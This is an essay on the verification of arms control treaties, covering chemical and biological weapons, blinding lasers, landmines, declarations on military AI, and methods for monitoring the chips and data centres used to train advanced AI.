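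Both treaties ban a purpose because neither could simply ban the materials. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and amount that fit that use. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, points out that this rule covers even chemicals nobody has discovered yet. But inspectors cannot measure an intention, so the chemical negotiators, whom Trapp advised, had to find other things for them to measure.

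### Lists, thresholds and declarations

The negotiators sorted chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to their danger as weapons and their importance to civilian industry.

| Group | Example | Civilian use | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost none | A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for purposes such as research and protection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Plants declare more than 1 tonne a year and face inspection above 10 tonnes |
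| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics and pesticides | Plants declare more than 30 tonnes a year and face inspection above 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Methanol | Fuels and solvents | Sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year face occasional inspection |

Governments collect the figures from their companies and declare them to the treaty's organisation, the OPCW. Its inspectors then visit a selection of plants, where they compare the records with the equipment, interview staff and sometimes take samples. Trapp notes that the strict accounting nuclear inspectors use does not suit chemistry, so the OPCW relies on risk assessment and spot checks. It does account for all declared weapons until their owners have destroyed them.

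According to the American Chemical Society, inspectors visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites between April 1997 and June 2014. A typical declared plant therefore had roughly a 40% chance of being inspected in those 17 years. These inspections make it risky to divert chemicals at a large, known factory, where many employees would have to keep the secret, but they don't help find undeclared factories.

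### Challenge inspections and trade secrets

The treaty provides challenge inspections for undeclared sites. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's 41-state Executive Council can stop the inspection. The accused state must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

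States could also use such a right to spy. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore obliges the host to give access but lets it protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Under this system, called managed access, the host may cover equipment, log off computers and put away papers. It can let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening every one, and it can protect a company's secret recipe by limiting the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the convention's schedules. If the host keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that there are no chemical weapons inside.

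*Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by NACWC, India's authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, traces mandatory challenge inspections to an American draft of 1984. The Soviet Union at first rejected the idea, then accepted it in 1987, the year of the INF Treaty. As with missiles, some Western officials then began to worry about foreign inspectors in their own buildings. In *Inspections on Request*, Cooper (1990), a technical adviser to the British delegation, wrote that the scope of these inspections was particularly hard to agree on.

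Governments worked on the problem by holding practice inspections. The records of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, list a trial inspection by New Zealand and two joint practice challenge inspections for early 1991 alone, and those from a year later list an Australian trial at a chemical plant. Britain held practice inspections at its own military sites. A study from IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs, used the trials to suggest improvements to the treaty's rules on confidential information.

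The chemical industry took part in the negotiations from 1986. Companies cooperated because they did not want the public to associate them with poison gas and because they preferred rules they had helped to write. The treaty also restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with countries outside it, so American companies later had a commercial interest in the United States joining.

Negotiators finished the treaty in September 1992, after some 25 years of talks (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1994). Politics, not a new sensor, explains much of the timing. Soviet policy had changed, Iraq had used gas against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens, and in 1991 the United States gave up its claim to a right to retaliate in kind. The trials also helped by reducing D, the loss from disclosed secrets in the simple model.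 They showed officials and managers how much they could hide from an inspector without defeating the inspection. This was a technical advance of a sort, in procedures rather than instruments.

### Destroyed stockpiles and hidden ones

On 7 July 2023 the United States finished destroying its chemical munitions, the last declared stockpile in the world. By then the OPCW (2023) had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. The OPCW has 193 member states, and the treaty it implements, the Chemical Weapons Convention, has eliminated more weapons of mass destruction under inspection than any other treaty.

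The treaty set a deadline of 2007 for destroying chemical weapons, with a possible extension to 2012, and both Russia and the United States missed the later date. Trapp describes how the members negotiated a response for more than a year and chose more reporting and visits over sanctions, because the two countries were late but were plainly destroying their weapons. Many members also neglected their paperwork. At the end of 1999, almost a third of the first declarations were still missing, and the United States was late in declaring its chemical industry.

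Deliberate cheating was a more serious failure. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes, but inspectors later found traces of nerve agent ingredients at a site where it had declared none. Its air force also kept using chlorine and sarin. Chlorine is on none of the schedules because industry uses so much of it. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its whole stockpile. In March 2018, someone used a Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, to poison a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed the Russian state. An AFP report on SpaceWar said in 2023 that some states probably still had secret reserves.

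Challenge inspections exist for such cases, but no state has ever requested one. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty but did not request an inspection there. In 2013, the Executive Council gave members a stronger tool for Syria. Inspectors were to visit any site a member identified, unless the OPCW's director-general thought the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter, and the Council could not intervene. No member used this tool either. Trapp thinks that states feared the political risks, and that a botched inspection could have damaged the procedure. After a chemical attack in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites instead. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded an inspection.

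An accuser has reasons to hesitate. It may have to reveal how it knows about the site, and if the host cleans up in time, the inspectors' report will seem to clear the host. The second reason is partly technical. Still, a cheat has little to fear from a right that no government has exercised in almost thirty years, and better equipment would not by itself make a government willing to exercise it.

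### A ban without inspectors

Until the late 1960s, diplomats discussed chemical and biological weapons together. Britain proposed separating them in 1968 because a biological ban looked easier. Most armies thought germs too slow and unpredictable for the battlefield, and in 1969 President Nixon unilaterally gave up American biological weapons. If a weapon has little military value, a state loses little when others cheat, so governments agreed to the 1972 convention without a way to verify compliance. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused or its ally may have a veto.

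Chevrier argues in *Verifying the Unverifiable*, an older article that its publisher put online in 2016, that the treaty nonetheless meets the American definition of "adequate" verification. The Soviet Union is a strong counterexample. It began greatly expanding its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it, and they learned the programme's real size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

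### The protocol and its rejection

In September 1994, a special conference of the treaty's members agreed on a mandate to negotiate the missing verification measures, as Dando and Whitby (2025) recount in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*. The negotiators looked to the chemical treaty for guidance, according to Tucker's *Verification Provisions of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. By spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a draft protocol of some 200 pages. It would require governments to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain vaccine plants. Inspectors would visit some declared sites at random, and could investigate a suspicious facility or outbreak if a member asked.

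On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that no rewording could save it. He argued mainly that the protocol would not catch or deter countries that wanted biological weapons, that it would endanger the secrets of American biodefence and American companies, and that it might weaken the controls that keep dangerous exports from such countries. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks have never resumed.

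Mahley's first reason had merit, since a country that was cheating would not declare its weapons laboratory, and random visits to declared sites would probably miss it. But American negotiators had spent years arguing for fewer declarations and less intrusive visits, partly to protect American secrets, and this made the protocol less likely to catch violators.

The simple model needs a change here, because the United States had already given up biological weapons and would keep the ban either way, so the protocol offered it only a better chance of catching others. With the earlier figure of 40 for the loss from undetected cheating, raising the chance of detection by ten percentage points is worth 4. If inspections would disclose secrets, at a loss of 5, a government should refuse. It should accept if the chance of detection rises by 30 points, which is worth 12. The European Union was willing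 to keep negotiating from Tóth's draft. Its members had the same detection technology as the United States, and several had large drug industries, but they had much less secret biodefence research to expose.

### Small quantities and large secrets

Some of the obstacles to inspecting for biological weapons would remain even if every government wanted inspections. Limits on stocks work tolerably for phosgene but do little to restrict anthrax, because a bacterial culture that doubles every half hour grows a millionfold in ten hours. An attacker also needs far less of a biological agent than of a chemical one. In 1993 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax spores, released over Washington on a calm night, could kill between one and three million people, while a tonne of sarin would kill no more than 8,000.

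The equipment for making biological weapons is also ordinary. In a secret project called Bacchus, a Pentagon team built a small germ factory in Nevada from parts bought on the open market and used it to make harmless bacteria. Samples are weaker evidence of a biological weapons program than of a chemical one. Sarin in a factory's pipes has almost no innocent explanation, but anthrax occurs in nature, and any laboratory developing an anthrax vaccine has a legitimate reason to keep it.

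UN inspectors in Iraq faced these difficulties after the 1991 Gulf War, even though they had far wider powers than the protocol would have granted. They visited the Al Hakam plant, which Iraq said made animal feed, but for years they could not prove that it had produced anthrax. The decisive evidence came from trade records, which showed that Iraq had imported some 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, many times what its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted to a weapons programme in July 1995. Inspectors can therefore uncover a biological programme if they have several years, access to suppliers' records and the powers that can be imposed on a defeated country.

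The remaining obstacles are political. Governments keep biodefence research secret because it would reveal which diseases they cannot yet treat, and sometimes because it comes close to what the treaty forbids. Six weeks after Mahley's speech, the New York Times disclosed Bacchus and a CIA project that had built copies of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials called both defensive, but an inspector who found the same work in a foreign country would have concluded that the country was developing biological weapons.

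Drug companies feared that inspections would expose their production methods and microbial strains. Russian inspectors had toured Pfizer sites in 1994 under a separate agreement, and the visits hardened the industry's opposition. The fear was understandable, though many of these companies were already subject to inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The dispute over exports is separate from the problem of detection. Article X of the biological treaty promises members access to equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Iran, Cuba and others have long wanted a way to challenge countries that refuse to sell, but the exporters insist on deciding for themselves what to sell.

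The United States was only partly responsible for the failure. China, Iran and others also disliked parts of Tóth's draft, so it might have failed even without Mahley's opposition. Technical difficulty limited what any protocol could have achieved, and political disagreement then kept members from adopting even a limited one.

### The working group since 2022

For two decades, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) hardly discussed verification. In December 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification as one of its seven topics. The group decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by February 2026 everyone agreed that the 2027 review conference should set up a new group on compliance and verification.

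Members disagree about what that group may discuss. The United States wanted to limit discussion to the treaty's first two articles, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Other delegations resisted, some because they also want the promise of peaceful trade verified. Members also disagree about whether all the measures must be legally binding, and in August the United States questioned the phrase "legally binding".

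CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that by late August delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, including almost all the points on what verification talks might cover. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions. Export controls were again the hardest subject, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes them as deeply contested. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and even full agreement would produce only a mandate for further talks.

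### An AI system "that everyone can trust"

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the biological weapons treaty "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised specialists after 24 years of American resistance. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged the treaty's members to stop analysing the details and use the political opening.

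So far little has come of it. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and that Washington published no plan and gave the working group no paper. On 15 December 2025 the State Department's Thomas DiNanno presented the idea at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the topics. DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their voluntary annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. When an audience member asked how anyone would establish that such a system worked, the speakers avoided the question. CBW Events' daily accounts of the August 2026 session report several American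 interventions but do not mention the AI system.

AI could help to sift trade data and scientific papers, and the Iraqi case suggests this would be valuable. But someone would still have to visit the sites it flagged. Suppose 5 of the world's 10,000 relevant laboratories make weapons. A system that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag about 204 laboratories, of which four or five would be making weapons. Identifying those few would take inspectors with a right of entry, and the treaty provides neither. Members would also have to supply honest data and trust whoever trained the model. A government that wanted AI verification would therefore have to support ordinary verification first, and American diplomats spent 2026 trying to narrow the talks on that.

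### Which one does military AI resemble?

Military AI is technically much closer to biological weapons than to chemical ones. Software is even easier to multiply than bacteria, so a limit on quantity would be meaningless for a targeting program. Such a program runs on ordinary electronics, and a laboratory that defends against enemy drones needs to build and study the same programs as one that attacks with them. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025) observes that a biological weapon may now be a workflow of data, design tools and DNA synthesis instead of a single object, and an AI targeting system can be described in a similar way. Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead the development of AI and that it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Nobody could write a lasting list of forbidden programs like the chemical schedules, which work because a substance such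 as sarin always has the same formula.

The weapons that carry the software are more like chemical weapons. An army needs many drones to win a battle with them, and factories, depots and wreckage are hard to hide. States could declare such weapons and use managed access to show inspectors a control station without revealing the code. The trial inspections of the 1980s and 1990s are also worth copying, because a government can rehearse inspections on its own bases without a treaty. These methods would reveal what an army owns, but only partly whether its drones choose their own targets.

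Military AI differs politically from both chemical and biological weapons. By 1972 the major powers considered biological weapons ineffective, and by 1992, when armies had masks, protective suits and accurate conventional bombs, they thought they could do without chemical weapons. The same powers are now buying AI weapons quickly. A verification system as good as the OPCW's would remove one of their objections to a ban, but they would still have to give up weapons they want.

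## Rules adopted without inspectors: blinding lasers, landmines and declarations on military AI

The biological weapons ban of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it on a vast scale. States have still kept making agreements that nobody formally checks, including bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions and, since 2023, declarations on military AI. Some of these agreements have worked fairly well, but the United States, Russia and China have mostly joined only those that require them to give up little.

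### Lasers that blind

By the mid-1990s armies had long used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. But a laser can also burn the retina of anyone who looks towards it, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted one that could do this. A Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes two or three kilometres away. On 13 October 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted by consensus a protocol against such weapons. According to *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996), it was the first ban in more than 100 years on a specific weapon that armies had not yet widely deployed.

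The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans states from using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently. The ban does not protect a soldier looking through binoculars. It also exempts blinding that is a side effect of a legitimate use, such as destroying a tank's gunsight while the gunner is looking through it. The Federation of American Scientists points out that states may still develop and stockpile the weapons. States also do not have to disclose what they hold or admit inspectors. Inter Press Service reported from the Vienna talks that delegates could not agree on whether to ban production or whether to include lasers that only dazzle.

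These gaps helped win over the major powers. A memo by Stop Killer Robots (2014) recounts that the United States feared a ban would restrict other lasers, including those that guide weapons. Sweden and others then agreed to limit the ban to anti-personnel weapons, and many major military powers accepted it. The Pentagon had announced its own policy against blinding lasers a few weeks before the conference. It also had selfish reasons for the policy, since any army could afford such lasers and American pilots depend on their eyes.

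The United States and China both gave up real but small blinding-laser programmes. The United States cancelled its rifle-mounted laser that October, and China later stopped making its own. The lasers added little to what armies could already do, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy can usually shoot him instead.

The protocol has been in force since 1998, and the United Nations' official treaty record, *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, lists 109 parties, including Russia, China, India, Israel and, since 2009, the United States. No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale, but smaller incidents are hard to judge. In 2018 the United States accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of pointing military lasers at American aircraft and slightly injuring two airmen, which China denied. Even if true, the accusation would not prove a violation, because the rule depends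 on what the laser's designers intended.

An inspector would find that intention about as hard to establish as whether a drone's software lets it choose targets. Governments adopted the rule anyway, so the difficulty of making such a distinction does not by itself prevent agreement. Two features of blinding lasers made the rule easier to accept. Routine use by an army would soon be discovered, because doctors would see the same burns in hundreds of patients. And a state would lose little if it missed some cheating, which had also helped governments accept the biological weapons ban without inspectors.

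The same conference also tried to strengthen the CCW's rules on landmines, but SIPRI records that it completed only the laser protocol. The delegations, the consensus rule and the lack of inspectors were the same for both weapons, but armies already had well over 100 million landmines and relied on them to guard borders and bases. This suggests that a weapon's military value matters more to whether states agree on rules than the means of checking compliance.

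### Leaving the consensus forum

The CCW's parties finished their landmine rules in May 1996. Armies could keep using anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them, as long as deminers could detect the mines. Some mines also had to self-destruct after a time. States could take up to nine years to comply with some of these requirements.

Supporters of a full ban decided not to try again in the CCW. In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of the following year to sign a treaty. They negotiated it in Oslo under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea and more time to comply, and stayed out when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty.

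Norway took the same route with cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area. Many bomblets fail to explode and then act like landmines. After CCW member states failed to agree to open negotiations in 2006, Norway invited willing states to hold their own, and they adopted a treaty in May 2008.

The United States later backed a weaker CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980, and Russia and China were willing to work with that approach. In 2011 about 50 states blocked the protocol because they thought it would legitimize newer cluster munitions. This time the consensus rule helped the supporters of a strict ban. They preserved their standard but gave up a limit on some of the largest arsenals.

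### Reports instead of inspections

The Mine Ban Treaty gives each member four years to destroy its stockpile and ten years to clear its minefields, although members can ask for more time for clearance. Every year, each government reports to the UN Secretary-General how many mines it still holds, how many it has destroyed and where the mined areas are. The cluster munition treaty requires similar reports and allows eight years to destroy stockpiles. No inspectorate checks the figures. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty can vote to send up to nine experts to investigate a suspected violation, but they have never done so.

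Campaigners do much of the checking instead. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines has members in more than 100 countries, according to its *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), and publishes a yearly account of who makes, uses and clears mines. Such reporting can embarrass a government. After campaigners and journalists documented the casualties, Yemen admitted in 2013 that its troops had laid mines near the capital two years earlier.

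Campaigners can monitor the landmine ban because mines stay in the ground, where deminers can dig them up and read their markings, and because they injure people who can describe what happened. The Libyan case suggests that campaigners could not monitor a treaty on autonomous weapons nearly as well.

### What the treaties changed

The effect on stockpiles is the easiest to measure. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines. By the end of 2023, members of the cluster munition treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks, which contained nearly 180 million bomblets. Governments report these figures themselves, but a state that wanted to keep its mines could have stayed out of the treaty.

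Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 166 members of the Mine Ban Treaty and 31 states outside it as of late 2025. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas have never joined. Campaigners estimate that Russia alone holds about 26 million mines. None of the three largest military powers has joined the cluster munition treaty either, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war.

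The treaty's effect on casualties is harder to establish. Recorded casualties fell from roughly 9,000 in 1999, when it took effect, to about 3,500 in 2013, then rose again. UN News (2025) reports 6,279 for 2024, the most in four years. Civilians made up 90% of them, and almost half were children. Common Dreams puts the total since 1999 at 165,724, or about 6,400 a year, so 2024 was close to an average year.

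These numbers don't isolate the treaty's effect. They include victims of other unexploded weapons, and a mine can kill someone decades after a soldier laid it. The end of several wars and money for clearance also contributed to the early decline, though the treaty helped to raise that money. In the preliminary figures for 2025 from Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2026), the highest counts are 1,602 in Syria and 745 in Myanmar, neither of which is a member. But Afghanistan, a member, had 497.

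Patterns of use are better evidence. Members have rarely laid new mines, and *Landmine Monitor* names Myanmar and Russia as the non-members that have recently used them extensively. This difference is partly because the states that most wanted mines did not sign. The treaty may also have influenced non-members. For about three decades the United States hardly used anti-personnel mines and did not export them, until it agreed in November 2024 to send some to Ukraine.

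### Russia's neighbours withdraw

In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) reports that they cited growing military threats from Russia. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025, also because of Russia.

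None of the five states that left the landmine treaty did so because it had caught another member cheating. Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines openly, so inspectors in all 166 member states could not have reassured Finland about Russia. Finland hesitated for years before joining in 2012, and then destroyed about a million mines. The treaty's text and its checks were the same when Finland left as when it joined, but the danger from Russia, which invaded Ukraine in 2022, had grown.

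Ukraine cannot complete a withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty until its war ends, because the treaty does not let members leave during an armed conflict. Ukraine first announced that it would withdraw, then told the other members in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations instead. Human Rights Watch (2025) calls the suspension unlawful because the treaty's prohibitions also apply during armed conflict. Several states have formally objected, but they have no practical way to stop Ukraine.

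Ukraine's case for using mines is stronger than most. Military analysts think mines could help slow the Russian advance, and Ukraine would lay them on its own land to defend itself. Opponents of their use reply that Ukrainian civilians would live with those mines long after the war. A rule that members drop when attacked also gives little protection, since mines do most of their harm during and after wars.

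If Russia stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, the states that left the landmine treaty would, by joining, again give up weapons that the army across the border was free to use. The landmine treaty still binds more than 150 states, but most of them do not expect a Russian attack.

### A declaration that most armies could live with

Governments have had less trouble agreeing on non-binding declarations about military AI. In February 2023 the United States presented a political declaration on the military use of AI and autonomy. By late 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. Under the declaration, governments should test their systems, review their legality, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch them off.

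American policy already required most of this, so the United States gave up almost nothing by signing. The first version also called for human control over every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left that out.

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has produced three texts.

| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
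|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, provides the counts for the first two summits and doubts there will be a fourth. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, lists the 45 states that have endorsed the latest text. Russia, India and Israel are also missing from the list.

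Nothing in the text seems to have threatened them. The declaration, published by REAIM (2026), begins by affirming that responsible military AI "can and should contribute to international peace and security". Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* describes its 20 principles, which include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and robust testing. Governments would share information about their national oversight only "where consistent with national security", so a state could endorse the text without revealing anything it wanted to hide.

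Poor verification cannot explain why the United States endorsed the 2023 and 2024 texts but not the 2026 one, since none of the three had inspectors. The administration had changed, as it had before the American vote against the three-day UN meeting. However, a government can be unwilling to sign with particular partners even when it has no objection to the text, and the refusal may have had more to do with American relations with Europe than with weapons. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported from the summit that transatlantic tension had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements.

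China's record is harder to interpret, since Xi Jinping led the country throughout. China endorsed a very general text in 2023 and declined a more concrete one in 2024, which included a paragraph on human control of nuclear weapons. This fits a government that accepts general promises and avoids specific ones, but with only three texts, the pattern could also be due to chance or a dislike of the hosts.

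Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey endorsed the 2026 text, but diplomats later accused them, among other countries, of resisting binding rules in Geneva. If the diplomats were right, these four governments accept the principles but not a legal duty to follow them. Fear of cheating could be part of the reason, because a binding rule puts a country at a greater disadvantage if it complies and its rivals do not. That fear explains the positions of the United States and Israel less well, because they also refused the non-binding text.

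### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that a US memorandum had already prohibited using AI to get around launch procedures. China had resisted saying anything similar in public.

Nobody outside can check this promise, and breaking it could cause a catastrophe, so it is an exception to the idea that states make unverified promises only where cheating would matter little. The two sides probably made it because neither wants to cheat. A leader who let a program start a nuclear war would lose control over the country's survival and gain little in return.

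In the simple model, let c be the chance that the other side tries to cheat. The condition for signing becomes

B > c(1 − p)L + D.

Suppose nobody can detect a violation, so p = 0, and there are no inspections, so D = 0. With L = 40 and a 5% chance that the rival will try to cheat, the expected loss is 2, so a state with only 3 to gain should sign. If the rival is certain to cheat, the expected loss is 40. A ban on drones that choose their own targets is closer to the second case, because an army might win battles by breaking it.

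Some leaders might be tempted to automate retaliation, for fear that a first strike would kill everyone able to order it. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for that purpose in the 1980s, though people still had to carry out the final launch. So c is probably low but not zero.

The Lima statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president with ten minutes to respond would depend on warning systems and intelligence reports, and the statement does not restrict AI in either. The 2023 American draft and the Seoul text used the word "informing" to cover them. China declined to endorse the Seoul text in September 2024 and accepted the narrower Lima wording two months later.

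*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (Perry World House, 2026) suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons together may be easier to reach than other agreements on either subject. The Lima statement supports this, at least for measures that each side would want to follow anyway. Perry World House, a research centre in Pennsylvania, has started a project to identify measures that China and different US leaders might accept.

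### The American and Chinese steps of 2026

During Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, does not count the agreement as arms control, because it restrains neither side and has no means of verification or enforcement. She compares it to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that made each side more transparent to the other and lowered the risk of accidental escalation.

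Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control, but does not mention military use. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the pledge would work.

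One of Bessent's two versions of the pledge would require humans to take part in every military decision that uses AI, which would rule out most autonomous weapons. The other covers only "major" actions and would hardly affect them. A drone that picks out one truck is not a major operation, and a general's order would be enough human involvement for an attack by 1,000 drones, even if the drones then chose every target themselves. The narrower reading is more likely, because the United States was resisting binding rules on these weapons in Geneva that same month.

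Still, in Spain in February both governments had declined to affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, and by Bessent's account they affirmed something close to it in November. Verification had not improved in those nine months, so a general fear of unverified promises cannot have stopped them in Spain. They may prefer a short understanding between two leaders to a longer text that other countries helped write. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could clarify which military actions count as major.

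## Monitoring the chips and data centres behind advanced AI

No outsider can check whether humans really take part in military decisions that use AI, as Trump and Xi reportedly agreed they should. Outsiders can see much more of the compute behind advanced AI, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run it. An army can copy a drone's targeting program onto a memory card, but training a leading AI model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Ten thousand H100s, the Nvidia chip researchers use as a unit of measurement, draw about 10 megawatts and need a building with heavy cooling equipment.

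The chips also come from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and that three firms make the special memory those processors need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

Methods for monitoring chips and data centres differ greatly in readiness. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, found that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work could provide some assurance with little preparation. Cheats could probably get around devices inside or attached to the chips until research advances substantially. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such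 as chips that count their own operations, are the least mature. The first four ratings below are Ansari's, and the last is based on the views of Baker and colleagues and of the engineers who designed the system.

| Method | What it shows | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites | Usable now for rough detection |
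| Chip inventories | Who owns how many chips | Smuggled chips and old sales without records | Trade data usable now, a full registry in the near term |
| Inspections | How many chips a site holds | Undeclared sites, changes between visits | Usable now |
| Chip location checks | Roughly where a chip is | What the chip is computing | Software version near term, tamper-resistant version needs research |
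| Recorded network traffic | Whether data going in and out match declared work | Computing whose results stay inside | Needs research, no hardware yet |

### Satellites and electricity meters

A data centre with 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs a row of cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a building that small with a row of them stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images but missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. If a state disguised its sites, nobody could rule out a hidden one with 10,000 chips or even several times as many.

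Electricity records may reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers a group of only 16 H100s, which would draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, roughly as much as 20 American homes. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use roughly that much or more on average. But training runs around the clock, while most businesses close at night. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a similarly steady load.

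Utilities already look for hidden electricity use. BC Hydro, in Canada, compared the power leaving its substations with its customers' meter readings to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each grower used about as much power as 16 AI chips.

Chips that draw power through a large factory's meter are harder to find. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the search would take around 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as the American workplace safety agency carries out. The method also misses sites with their own generators. Above all, it needs utilities to share their records, and a government hiding its own programme could withhold or falsify them.

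### Counting and locating the chips

Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has found the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million. A million chips in one place would draw about a gigawatt and be almost impossible to miss, but satellites could not detect them if they were spread over 10,000 sites of 100 chips each. New chips are easier to follow because few factories make them, and a registry could record each one from the factory to the data centre.

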